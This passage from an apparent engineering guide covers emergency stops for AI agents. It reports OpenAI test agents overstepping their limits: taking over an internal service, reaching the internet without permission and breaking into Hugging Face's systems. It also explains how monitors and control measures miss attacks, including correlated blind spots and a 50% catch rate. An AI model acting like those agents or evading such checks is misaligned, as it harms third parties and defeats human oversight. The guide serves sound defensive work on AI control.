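| Date | Sign or event | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
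| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The significance of the messages was still not clear to the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity caused an outage, and responders found that agents had taken over an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then resumed testing on 7 July |
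| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Nothing, as it didn't notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | Nothing, as it didn't notice |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of accounts on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the test runs |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in | It blocked the test completely and disclosed its role |

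Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The alert on 27 June was one it failed to act on. The detector worked and the responders found the source, but they decided not to stop the test, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Stopping that run might not have prevented the break-in, since agents in other runs could have found their own way out, but it would probably have led to a closer look at the tests.

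In late May the problem was escalation, because the team that saw the activity and the people who later had to decide whether to stop didn't have the same information. From 8 to 18 July, OpenAI didn't detect what its agents were doing outside the company. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and that OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

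The alert on 19 July was partly luck, because it came from agents' actions against OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says those actions did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in. Without them, the company might have learned about its role in the break-in from Hugging Face.

Stopping the agents also took a long time. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all the work it knew of that used the same family of internal models. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

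OpenAI already had AI monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The monitors covered many of its major training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but did not run on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

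That result is encouraging, but it comes from an incident OpenAI had already studied in detail. During the investigation, OpenAI improved its monitoring methods specifically to recognise this kind of behaviour, so the result may not carry over to other kinds. A page also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June nobody stopped the test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents it was testing took action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring as one of three changes it made before resuming them. Examining logs only after a test is too late to stop an incident, though it can still explain what happened.

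### The 30-minute rule

Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, staff must pause unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the responders had confirmed that the suspicious activity was real and had traced it to a test. If the rule had existed then and the alert had been rated that severe, they would have had to pause the test.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the monitoring system is designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something, and that staff then have another 30 minutes to decide, so the two steps can take an hour. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page within a short time, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

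An hour is too long for the purchasing agent. With one minute for the meter to update and one to cut off access, the whole response could take 62 minutes, during which the agent could spend $124,000. With the same limit and allowances as before, the set point would be

$100,000 − ($2,000 × 62) − $15,000 − $5,000 = −$44,000.

So OpenAI's rule can't protect this company unless the agent spends more slowly. The rule may be enough for a test whose agents do little damage in an hour, as long as their isolation holds.

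The company can give one person ten minutes to decide, as in the original calculation. It can also halt the agent automatically and have a person review the decision afterwards. Or it can use a tiered response, in which a rule first limits what the agent can do and a person then decides whether to halt it.

Suppose the first tier slows the agent to $500 a minute. The slowdown takes two minutes to take effect, during which the agent can still spend $4,000. People then get the full hour to investigate, and the cut-off takes another minute. The agent can spend at most $30,500 in those 61 minutes, so the first tier can trip at $45,500 and still keep the total within the limit.

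| Response | Longest time until the halt | Set point |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic halt, with human review afterwards | 2 minutes | $76,000 |
| A person has ten minutes to decide | 12 minutes | $56,000 |
| Automatic slowdown, then an hour for people to decide | 63 minutes | $45,500 |
| No slowdown, and an hour for people to be alerted and decide | 62 minutes | −$44,000 |

The tiered response takes the longest but still works, because the agent can do much less harm while people are thinking. It also makes a false alarm less disruptive, since the agent can continue with small purchases. If staff don't answer within the hour, the agent should halt automatically. Otherwise it would keep spending $500 a minute indefinitely.

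Another kind of first tier holds back individual actions. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring can stall risky actions and alert people. In one mode of OpenAI's coding product, Codex, a second model checks actions that need extra permissions before they run, and can block them or ask the user. In preliminary experiments on recorded runs from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that this check would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

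Checking an action before it runs delays the agent, but no harm accumulates during the check. This suits actions such as emailing a bid document, where a single action does all the damage. It would be a poor way to handle all 7,200 calls the purchasing agent makes each hour, especially if a person had to approve them.

### Most alarms are false

Dangerous runs are so rare that even an accurate detector will flag far more harmless runs than dangerous ones. If every alarm triggered an automatic halt, most halts would therefore stop harmless runs, even though an automatic halt gives the purchasing agent the best set point.

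Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 runs a day, and one run every ten days is dangerous. The company's detector catches 99% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Over ten days, it checks a million runs, raises about 1,000 false alarms and probably catches the one dangerous run. So only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

In general, if *p* is the proportion of runs that are dangerous, *s* is the proportion of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the proportion of harmless runs that it flags, then the probability that an alarm is real is

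*ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Here *p* is one in a million, *s* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.001, which gives 0.00099.

Whether it makes sense to stop on every alarm depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If missing a dangerous run costs *M* and a false trip costs *F*, then stopping every time pays when

*M* ÷ *F* > (1 − *p*)*f* ÷ (*ps*),

which is about 1,000 in this example. (This assumes that a stop prevents the whole harm. If it prevents only half, the miss has to cost twice as much.)

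If a false trip interrupts one run and costs $20, stopping on every alarm pays as long as a miss costs more than about $20,000. If each trip instead halts every agent in the company and costs $50,000, a miss has to cost more than $50 million, and the company would also halt all its agents about every 14 minutes. A narrow first stop is therefore much easier to justify, and the company can save the company-wide stop for cases with stronger evidence.

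For a terminal risk, a ratio of 1,000 may be easy to reach. A company that would go bankrupt after a miss should probably accept many thousands of $20 interruptions. The harder problem is estimating *p* for events that have hardly ever happened. If there is only one dangerous run in 100 days, the required ratio rises to about 10,000.

Having people check every alarm first also has drawbacks. With about 100 alarms a day, the checks would take 50 hours of work a day if each lasted the full 30 minutes. Reviewers would see about 1,000 false alarms for every real one, and might well start dismissing alarms by habit. Knight's employees received 97 emails about a real fault and didn't act on any of them.

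The best way to make alarms more believable is to reduce false ones. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless runs, about one alarm in 100 would be real. Increasing the catch rate from 99% to 99.9% would barely change that proportion. But a detector with a stricter threshold for raising alarms usually misses more real cases. AISI repeatedly adjusted a monitor for cheating by AI models to reduce false alarms, and warns that the monitor may still miss some cases.

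A catch rate of 99% is also optimistic for a deliberate attack. According to Axios, Anthropic's monitoring for its Claude Opus 4.6 model caught 50% of malicious behaviour. At that rate, with the same false alarms, only about one alarm in 2,000 would be real, and half of the dangerous runs would raise no alarm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report from AISI, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

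### Two out of three

Engineers at nuclear and chemical plants often guard against unnecessary shutdowns by using three detectors and shutting down only when at least two detect danger. A single faulty detector then can't cause an unnecessary shutdown or prevent a necessary one.

Suppose each detector misses a dangerous run with probability *m* and flags a harmless one with probability *f*. If their errors are independent, a two-out-of-three system misses a danger when exactly two detectors miss it or all three do:

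P(miss) = 3*m*²(1 − *m*) + *m*³ = 3*m*² − 2*m*³.

The same reasoning gives

P(false trip) = 3*f*² − 2*f*³.

For the detector in the earlier example, *m* is 0.01 and *f* is 0.001. The table compares the possible voting rules over 100,000 runs a day.

| Rule for stopping | Dangerous runs missed | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 100 a day |
| Any of three | 0.0001% | 300 a day |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 3 in ten days |
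| All three | 3% | 1 in about 27 years |

Two-out-of-three voting is better than a single detector in both respects. About one alarm in four would now be real. An automatic halt would then be easy to defend, because stopping on every alarm would be worthwhile even if a miss did only slightly more than three times as much harm as a false trip.

Unfortunately, this depends on the detectors making independent errors, and AI monitors' errors often aren't independent. Models trained on similar data by similar methods tend to have the same blind spots, so an email that looks harmless to one will often look harmless to the others. Monitors that read the same log will all miss an action that the log leaves out. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Such a monitor may share blind spots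 with the agent it is watching.

Even a small overlap has a large effect. Suppose that 10% of each detector's errors are shared by all three and the rest are independent. The probability of a false trip is then approximately

0.1*f* + 3(0.9*f*)²,

or about ten false trips a day instead of three in ten days. Only about one alarm in 100 would be real. The same overlap raises the share of missed dangers from 0.03% to about 0.12%. This is still much better than one detector, but almost all of the remaining errors are now the shared ones, and adding a fourth similar monitor would hardly help. The 10% is only an illustration, and the true overlap between two AI monitors could be much higher.

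Anthropic's tests show that repeated checks can be far from independent. Anthropic put each of 40 simulated attacks through its monitoring ten times. The monitoring caught 8 attacks every time, 12 some of the time and 20 never, so it caught at least 23% of attacks in an average trial. If every attack had been equally hard to spot and the trials had been independent, the monitoring would have missed at most about 3 of the 40 in all ten trials. Some attacks were invisible to this monitoring, so running it again didn't help catch them.

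Combining detectors works better when they measure different things. For the purchasing agent, these could be a model that reads its messages, a fixed rule that compares payments with orders, and an alert from the bank. A fake invoice might fool the first two without affecting the third. At OpenAI, the alert that finally led to the stop came from an ordinary security tool that monitored account use and didn't depend on understanding what the agents wrote.

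Voting doesn't always work for detectors that measure different things, though. If only one of them can detect a particular danger, a two-out-of-three rule will always miss it. For example, neither the bank nor a rule about payments can detect that the agent is about to email a confidential bid to a competitor, so an alarm from the model that reads the agent's messages has to be enough to hold the email back.

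## Choosing the state the system stops in

A badly chosen halt state can do more harm than the fault that triggered the stop. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk AI system "in a safe state" but, as Perez points out, it does not specify what counts as one.

A sound halt state passes four tests:

- The system can reach it in time from every state in which it operates.
- It stays safe even if nobody does anything more.
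- It latches, so the system stays halted after the alarm has cleared.
- It leaves the system no authority to act.

A car in a garage with its key in the owner's pocket passes all four, but a paused purchasing agent fails the last one because it still has its payment credential.

"Every state in which it operates" includes start-up, maintenance and overload, and for the purchasing agent, the moment halfway through a batch of payments. This makes it harder to cover than it sounds. In control theory terms, all of these states must lie in the recoverable set, with the halt state as the target. People can easily make the mistake of testing a stop only while the system is running normally, when they are least likely to need it.

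A halt state can also stop being safe if it lasts too long. Halting a purchasing agent for an afternoon does no harm, but after a few weeks the factory runs out of parts. The designer should work out how long the halt state stays safe and arrange for something else to take over before then.

### Five states and the events between them

Engineers often describe this kind of behaviour as a state machine, a list of the states a system can be in and the events that move it between them. The purchasing agent's state machine could look like this.

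| State | What the agent can do | What moves it to another state |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Anything its permissions allow | An early alarm moves it to restricted. A stop condition or a person's order moves it to stopping. |
| Restricted | Spend up to $500 a minute | A person who clears the alarm returns it to running. A stop condition, or an hour without an answer from staff, moves it to stopping. |
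| Stopping | Nothing new, while a separate program cancels what it can | The end of the cleanup, or a ten-second timer if that runs out sooner, moves it to halted. |
| Halted | Nothing | Only an authorised person can move it to released. |
| Released | Small purchases under supervision | A person who is satisfied with the checks returns it to running. A stop condition moves it to stopping. |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends a similar range of interventions for AI agents, from throttling and pausing to isolation and full termination. It advises developers to build these controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, so that they work whatever the model decides.

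The table has no transition from stopping back to running, so the stop continues even if the alarm clears two seconds into it. Nothing the agent does can get it out of the halted state either.

Rebooting a server can accidentally cause a state transition that the design leaves out. If the orchestrator always starts in the running state, a power cut or a routine update undoes the stop. The company should store the current state where the agent can't change it and where it will survive a loss of power. If the orchestrator can't read the stored state, it should start in the halted state.

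### When "off" is dangerous

An aircraft that loses power in flight still has to land. A car that stops dead in a motorway lane may cause a crash behind it. On an electricity grid, generation has to match demand from second to second, so if the controller that adjusts the generators shuts down, the mismatch can grow until customers lose power. If a pump stops delivering a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure, the pressure can fall within minutes. Perez gives the example of chemical plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in sequence.

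In all these cases, a physical process continues after its controller has stopped. The designer then has several alternatives to switching everything off.

The simplest option is to freeze, holding the last output. This suits a robot arm that is holding a load, but a drug pump that keeps its last setting may give an overdose as the patient's condition changes. A controlled stop, as in category 1, brings the system to rest before cutting its power. Another option is to return to a known position, as when a lift goes to the nearest floor and opens its doors. The system can also hand over to a simpler controller that keeps the essential work going.

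The right state depends on whether the process can come to rest. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that ground vehicles and aircraft that land vertically can stop in a safe place, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle and a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit. Circling isn't a halt state by the four tests, because something has to keep flying the aircraft and the fuel will run out.

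Designers can get around this by treating the AI and the machine separately. The AI goes into a latched halt state with no authority, while a simpler autopilot flies the aircraft to an airport. This works only if the autopilot is ready when it takes over and the aircraft isn't in a dive that the autopilot can't pull out of.

### A simple controller in reserve

The best-known design for such a handover is the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" and describes the architecture as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), which applies the design to autonomous vehicles, compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

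A Simplex system has a complex controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. Many times a second, it goes through these steps:

1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module predicts the state the system would be in after that action.
3. It checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe from there.
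4. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, the simple controller takes over.

Write *x* for the current state, *u* for the proposed action, *F*(*x*, *u*) for the predicted next state and *R* for the recoverable set. The switching rule is then

apply *u* if *F*(*x*, *u*) is in *R*; otherwise apply the simple controller's action.

If the system starts in *R*, it never leaves. Every action the decision module accepts leads to another state in *R*, and the simple controller by definition keeps the system in *R* when it takes over. This argument holds only if the prediction is right, but like the racecar proof, it doesn't depend on how the complex controller behaves.

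*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common shortcut that avoids predicting each action. Engineers shrink the recoverable set by a margin equal to the fastest rate at which the state can change, multiplied by the time between checks. The simple controller takes over as soon as the system leaves the smaller set.

Simplex is one form of runtime assurance, a class of mechanisms that check an untrusted controller while the system is running and override it if necessary. Other forms change the proposed action only as much as safety requires, instead of switching controllers. The system then runs more smoothly, but this can't replace a halt because the untrusted controller is still operating the system.

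### The switching rule for a car and a wall

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate recoverability with a car heading for a wall. Suppose the simple controller just applies the brakes, which slow the car by *b* metres per second every second. At speed *v*, the car needs a distance of *v*² ÷ 2*b* to stop. Between two checks, which are Δ seconds apart, the complex controller might accelerate at its maximum rate, *a*. So the decision module has to brake if the distance to the wall, *d*, satisfies

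*d* < *v*Δ + ½*a*Δ² + (*v* + *a*Δ)² ÷ 2*b*.

The first two terms are the distance the car could cover before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. For a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with *b* = 5, *a* = 3 and Δ = 0.1, this comes to

2 + 0.015 + 41.2 = 43.2 metres.

Braking from 20 metres per second takes 40 metres, and the other 3.2 metres allow for the complex controller driving for one more tenth of a second. The purchasing agent's set point has the same form, but it is measured in money instead of metres.

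Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes work half as well. The switch should happen at 84.4 metres, but a decision module designed for dry roads still switches at 43.2 metres. The car hits the wall at about 49 km/h, even though the switch and the brakes both worked as designed. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) makes the general point that the switching logic is limited by how well engineers have characterised the recoverable region. It is about adapting that region to the context while the system runs, with several candidate fallback controllers instead of one.

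### A rescue over Arizona

The best-documented success of this approach is Auto GCAS, a system on the F-16 fighter that prevents collisions with the ground. It repeatedly predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, which rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. If that path would come too close to the terrain, the system takes control from the pilot.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over from the unconscious student, who was the untrusted controller in this case, and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

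The engineers ranked doing no harm as the first requirement for Auto GCAS (the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System), not interfering as the second, and preventing collisions as the third. For example, the system must not start a recovery during landing or refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly to perform it. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

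To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and begin a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the engineers chose a margin of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would have pulled up before that point, so a later intervention doesn't count as a nuisance.

Auto GCAS gives control back once the aircraft is clear of the ground. This makes sense for a pilot who may have regained consciousness, but an AI agent that has just tried to pay a fraudster may try again if it gets control back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which return control as soon as possible, from reversionary controllers, which take over the rest of the task. If an emergency stop needs a fallback controller, it needs a reversionary one.

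Returning control too soon also makes a system switch back and forth, which a latch prevents. If the purchasing agent stops when unchecked payments reach $56,000 and restarts as soon as the total falls below that, approving one $200 invoice would restart it, and its next purchase could stop it again.

### Where Simplex falls short

The guarantee holds only while the simple controller and the decision module keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. A fault in the shared operating system that crashes the decision module leaves the machine unprotected.

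*S3A* (2012) puts the simple controller and the decision module on a separate chip, so they still work if malware infects the computer running the complex controller. For an AI agent, the equivalent is to run the fallback and the enforcement point on servers separate from the agent's, under accounts the agent can't use.

A bigger problem for AI agents is that the decision module has to predict what an action will lead to. It can predict where a car will be in a tenth of a second, because cars obey simple physics, and it can predict an account balance after a payment. But nobody has equations for what happens after an agent sends an email. Simplex therefore suits an agent's spending much better than its emails, for which the company has to rely on prohibitions and on checks before sending.

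### Chernobyl's shutdown rods

The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 shows why a halt state has to be reachable from every operating state. According to Nuclear Engineering International's timeline, at 01:23:40 an operator pressed the button that drops all the control rods into the reactor. Three seconds later, alarms signalled that power was rising too fast. The operating log then recorded severe shocks and noted that the rods had stopped before reaching the bottom. The reactor was in ruins six or seven seconds after the operator pressed the button.

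Control rods normally slow the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. At Chernobyl, a length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with water beneath it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water before the absorber arrived, so the reaction in the lower part of the core sped up.

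Whether this raised the whole core's reactivity (a measure of how quickly the chain reaction grows) depended on the reactor's condition beforehand. Chan and Dastur (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Positive Scram Reactivity to Neutronic Decoupling in the RBMK-1000*, calculated the effect for different vertical distributions of neutrons. Inserting the rods lowered reactivity, as intended, if the distribution peaked in the middle, but raised it if the distribution dipped there.

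Experts still disagree about how much the rods contributed. Some think the runaway began when the pumps slowed and water at the bottom of the core started to boil, while others think the rods set it off. On either view, the emergency shutdown couldn't bring the reactor to a safe state from the condition it was in.

A software stop can have a similar flaw. Suppose the purchasing agent's stopping program cancels every open order before it cuts off access, at two cancellations a second. In a test with 20 open orders, this takes ten seconds. If the agent malfunctions and places 5,000 orders, cancelling them takes more than 40 minutes, and the agent's credentials stay valid throughout. The stopping state in the table has a ten-second timer because the stop would otherwise take longer the worse the malfunction was.

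### The minimal risk condition

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls a driverless car's halt state the "minimal risk condition". According to the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), a user or the automated system may bring the vehicle to this condition to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't be completed. The 2021 version of the standard describes it as a stable, stopped condition.

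Who has to bring a vehicle to its halt state depends on the level of driving automation. At levels 4 and 5, the automated system must do it (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2022). At level 3, the system may ask a person to take over instead. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* notes that driving and performing the fallback are distinct functions, so a system that can do one can't necessarily do the other.

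The right place to stop also varies. In BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, for example, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt immediately. The industry is still working on its vocabulary, and in December 2025 AVSC (2025) published a taxonomy of the ways a driverless vehicle can be stopped.

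Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk in a minimal risk condition doesn't have to be minimal, and that J3016 excludes safety from its scope. The definition also omits two of the four tests. A "stable, stopped" car can still have the authority to drive, and the phrase doesn't require it to stay stopped until someone releases it.

### The Cruise robotaxi that moved again

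On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructs what happened next from the reports that Cruise commissioned.

| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and then runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
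| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and find it already pulling over |
| 5.8 | It detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. Her legs obstructed the wheel and made it slip, and without that slip the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

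The second movement was part of the design. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says the software was designed to either pull out of traffic or stay put after a collision, depending on the type of collision. This time it classed a run-over as a side impact and pulled over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering consultancy Exponent traced the decision to errors about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was.

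The car had reached a good halt state at 1.78 seconds, but a twentieth of a second later it left that state by itself to pull over. There are good reasons to pull over, since a stopped car in a traffic lane is a hazard. Koopman suggests that the design may also have been influenced by San Francisco's heavy criticism of Cruise for stranded robotaxis that blocked its streets. But if the car had waited ten seconds, the remote staff, who could see and hear what had happened, could have told it to stay where it was. Koopman recommends a brief wait like this after any detected collision.

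Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles of driving. The company said that with the update, the car would have stayed still. The update corrects the software's choice for this type of collision, whereas a latch would also cover collisions that the software misjudges in some new way.

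### What "halted" means for a software agent

A software agent has no physical movement to watch, so people need another way to tell that it has stopped. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tests whether an agent halts when told to while checking the health of a server. The researchers give the order after the agent's first or second command and count the agent as stopped only if it issues no further commands. They record separately whether its final message mentions the halt, because an agent can acknowledge an order without obeying it.

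*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, has similar criteria. After an interruption, an agent fails if it runs queued operations, publishes results or resumes without clearance. It may read the status of its work, save a checkpoint, hold or cancel pending operations, and ask for permission to resume.

Both of these test whether an agent obeys. An emergency stop has to produce the same result when the agent doesn't, so the company shouldn't leave the cancelling and saving to the agent. In the state machine above, a separate program does this during the stopping state. Besides the orchestrator, the stop has to deal with everything that could act on the agent's behalf:

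- **Sub-agents.** The stop halts every sub-agent, including any that another sub-agent started. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that this requires reliable tracking of all the work that an agent has delegated to others. The purchasing company could give credentials only to sub-agents that are on a register, so that an unregistered one can't buy anything.
- **Timers.** The scheduler is off. If the stop merely delays the repeat orders, they will all go out later.
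- **Queued jobs and messages.** The inbox can keep receiving messages, but no worker program picks them up. Holding the queue is better than deleting it, since investigators will want to see it.

Actions that have already started are the hardest to handle. Khan tested five Python frameworks by cancelling runs while a tool was busy on a separate thread, which is a part of a program that runs alongside the rest. In all five, the tool's action took effect after the program had reported the cancellation.

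Temporal, a system that records each step of a program so that the program can resume after a crash, had the same problem. A step that sent regular heartbeats detected the cancellation and stopped, but a step without them continued.

Khan proposes an enforcement point outside the framework, which the paper calls a gate. Once someone cancels a run, the gate rejects any request from that run that arrives afterward. In the tests, the gate blocked every violation on all six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each change. It can't stop an action that bypasses it or that it has already let through.

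For the purchasing agent, the control panel should show "halted" only when the enforcement point is refusing all of the agent's requests. Even then, someone may have to sort out half-finished orders before restarting the agent.

### When others depend on the agent

Halting an agent may harm the people who rely on it, even if the halted agent is safe. Suppose the agent that orders a factory's bearings is halted. The factory uses 200 bearings a day, has 1,000 in stock and waits three days for a delivery. The stock lasts five days, so somebody has to order more within two days of the halt. The halt state is safe for those two days, which gives the company time to investigate without rushing the restart.

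If the investigation takes longer, a person can place the orders, or a simple program can take over, as in Simplex. The program might reorder a fixed list of parts from approved suppliers at the last agreed price, up to $5,000 a day. It will miss bargains and can't negotiate, but even if every order is a mistake, it can spend no more in a day than the agent could in two and a half minutes.

The fallback program needs its own login and payment credential, because the stop revokes the agent's. It also mustn't take jobs from the agent's queue, because it would then place any fraudulent order the agent had queued.

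Other programs may depend on the agent from minute to minute. Perez compares this to a railway, where stopping one train affects the rest of the network. If the agent stops responding, a supplier's program may treat this as an outage and keep retrying, or carry on with an old price. A fixed reply that the agent is halted, with the name of a person to contact, lets suppliers switch to their fallbacks. A small program can send this reply without giving the agent any access.

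The company may find that the simple program does the job well enough. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller alone would meet the requirements, since the extra parts add cost and can fail. It would be more worrying to find that neither a simple program nor the available staff can keep the factory supplied. The agent would then have no halt state that stays safe for long, and the company should find that out before it hands over the purchasing.

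## Cutting off credentials, network and computing power

An agent in its halt state has no authority, and someone other than the agent has to revoke that authority. To do so in an emergency, the company needs a list of everything the agent can use to act.

### The resource inventory

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) use the term "carrier" for anything that can hold, pass on or exercise an agent's authority. Besides credentials, their list includes queued messages, timers, reservations, retry records and webhooks (web addresses that another company's program calls when something happens).

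In one example, an operator cancels an agent's task and gets a confirmation, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. But the agent had already made a reservation with another company and left a message in a queue, and a worker program can still pick up the message and complete the deal.

The purchasing agent's inventory might look like this.

| Resource | Who can remove it | What may survive |
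|---|---|---|
| Accounts and logins | The manufacturer, or the supplier whose system it is | Tokens already in use |
| Tokens and keys | Whoever issued them | Copies in old scripts; tokens that services check without asking the issuer |
| Open connections | Whoever runs the network or the other end | Requests already sent |
| Queued jobs, timers and webhooks | The owner of the queue or scheduler | Jobs that a worker has already picked up |
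| Sub-agents | Whoever runs their orchestrator | Sub-agents on other firms' servers |
| Computing power and model access | The cloud company and the model's provider | Servers that are already running |
| Money | The bank or card company | Payments already sent |

The company should know in advance what each cut will and won't stop. For example, reducing a computing quota to zero usually prevents new servers from starting but doesn't stop those already running. A block at the bank limits how much the company can lose to fraud even if every other cut fails, but it doesn't prevent the agent from leaking a bid.

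### One gate for every action

With 40 suppliers, the company would have to cancel 40 logins, some of them when it is night at the supplier. An enforcement point reduces most of this work to a single change. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which one component intercepts each request and a separate service decides whether to permit it. The security team controls the rules, so in an emergency it can change this agent's rule to "refuse everything".

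Cutting off an agent's access works much better if the agent never holds the credentials. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs in which a custodian keeps them. A purchasing agent, for example, would ask the custodian for an order, and the custodian would check that the agent has permission and then place the order using the supplier login. The security company CrowdStrike does something similar. According to its *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, a proxy adds the credentials to each request after it leaves the agent's process. To halt the purchasing agent, the company running it would only have to switch off the agent's access to the custodian. No supplier would have to cancel a login, because the agent has none that it could use elsewhere.

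The gate has to check for a stop at every action, not just at login. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a kill switch that takes effect on the agent's next action rather than when its credential expires. According to the paper, the check has to add little overhead because it runs on every request, and operators hesitate to use a slow kill switch. Speed shouldn't be a problem for the purchasing agent, which makes two calls a second, since Khan's gate could handle about 12,000 a second while keeping a durable record of them.

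If the gate breaks, it should refuse everything. If CrowdStrike's sandbox can't load a configuration file, it treats this as a fatal error instead of running without rules. If a request needs a person's approval and nobody answers in time, the system denies it.

### Paths that operators forgot

Actions that bypass the gate continue after the stop, and the control panel doesn't show them. If 1% of the purchasing agent's calls bypass the gate, the agent will still make 72 calls per hour after the company believes it has stopped the agent.

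These paths are easy to overlook. A test script may contain an old supplier key. An agent that operates a web browser may be logged in as an employee. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* points out that such an agent bypasses the controls on programming interfaces, and that services can hardly tell it apart from the person. A shared folder can also be a path. If the accounts department pays every invoice in a folder each night, an agent that can write to that folder can cause payments without using the network. Khan's gate by itself does not cover shared files.

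Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes how an administrator can block every agent identity in a company at once. But the block could miss agents built with earlier versions of Microsoft's tools, because they may have ordinary application identities instead.

The most practical defence is to block connections by default, so that the agent's servers can connect only to the gate. A forgotten network path then fails the first time anyone uses it, and someone has to remove it or route it through the gate. Without the block, the path might go unnoticed until the emergency. CrowdStrike acknowledges that an unanticipated kind of action would bypass its gates for commands and tool calls, and it relies on network rules and isolated machines to contain such actions.

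### Revoking a token

Many online services control access with OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving programs limited access to accounts. Typically, an issuer gives the program an access token and a refresh token. The program sends the access token with every request. Access tokens often last about an hour, and the program uses the refresh token to get new ones.

Revocation has four steps:

1. The company disables the agent's account with the issuer, so that the agent can't log in again.
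2. The issuer cancels the refresh token, so that the agent can't renew its access.
3. The issuer cancels the agent's current access tokens, if it supports this.
4. The services that accept those tokens find out that they are no longer valid.

Revoking a system's tokens may not cut off its access immediately. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the standard known as RFC 7009, requires issuers to support revocation of refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. It also warns that in practice a revocation may reach some servers before others.

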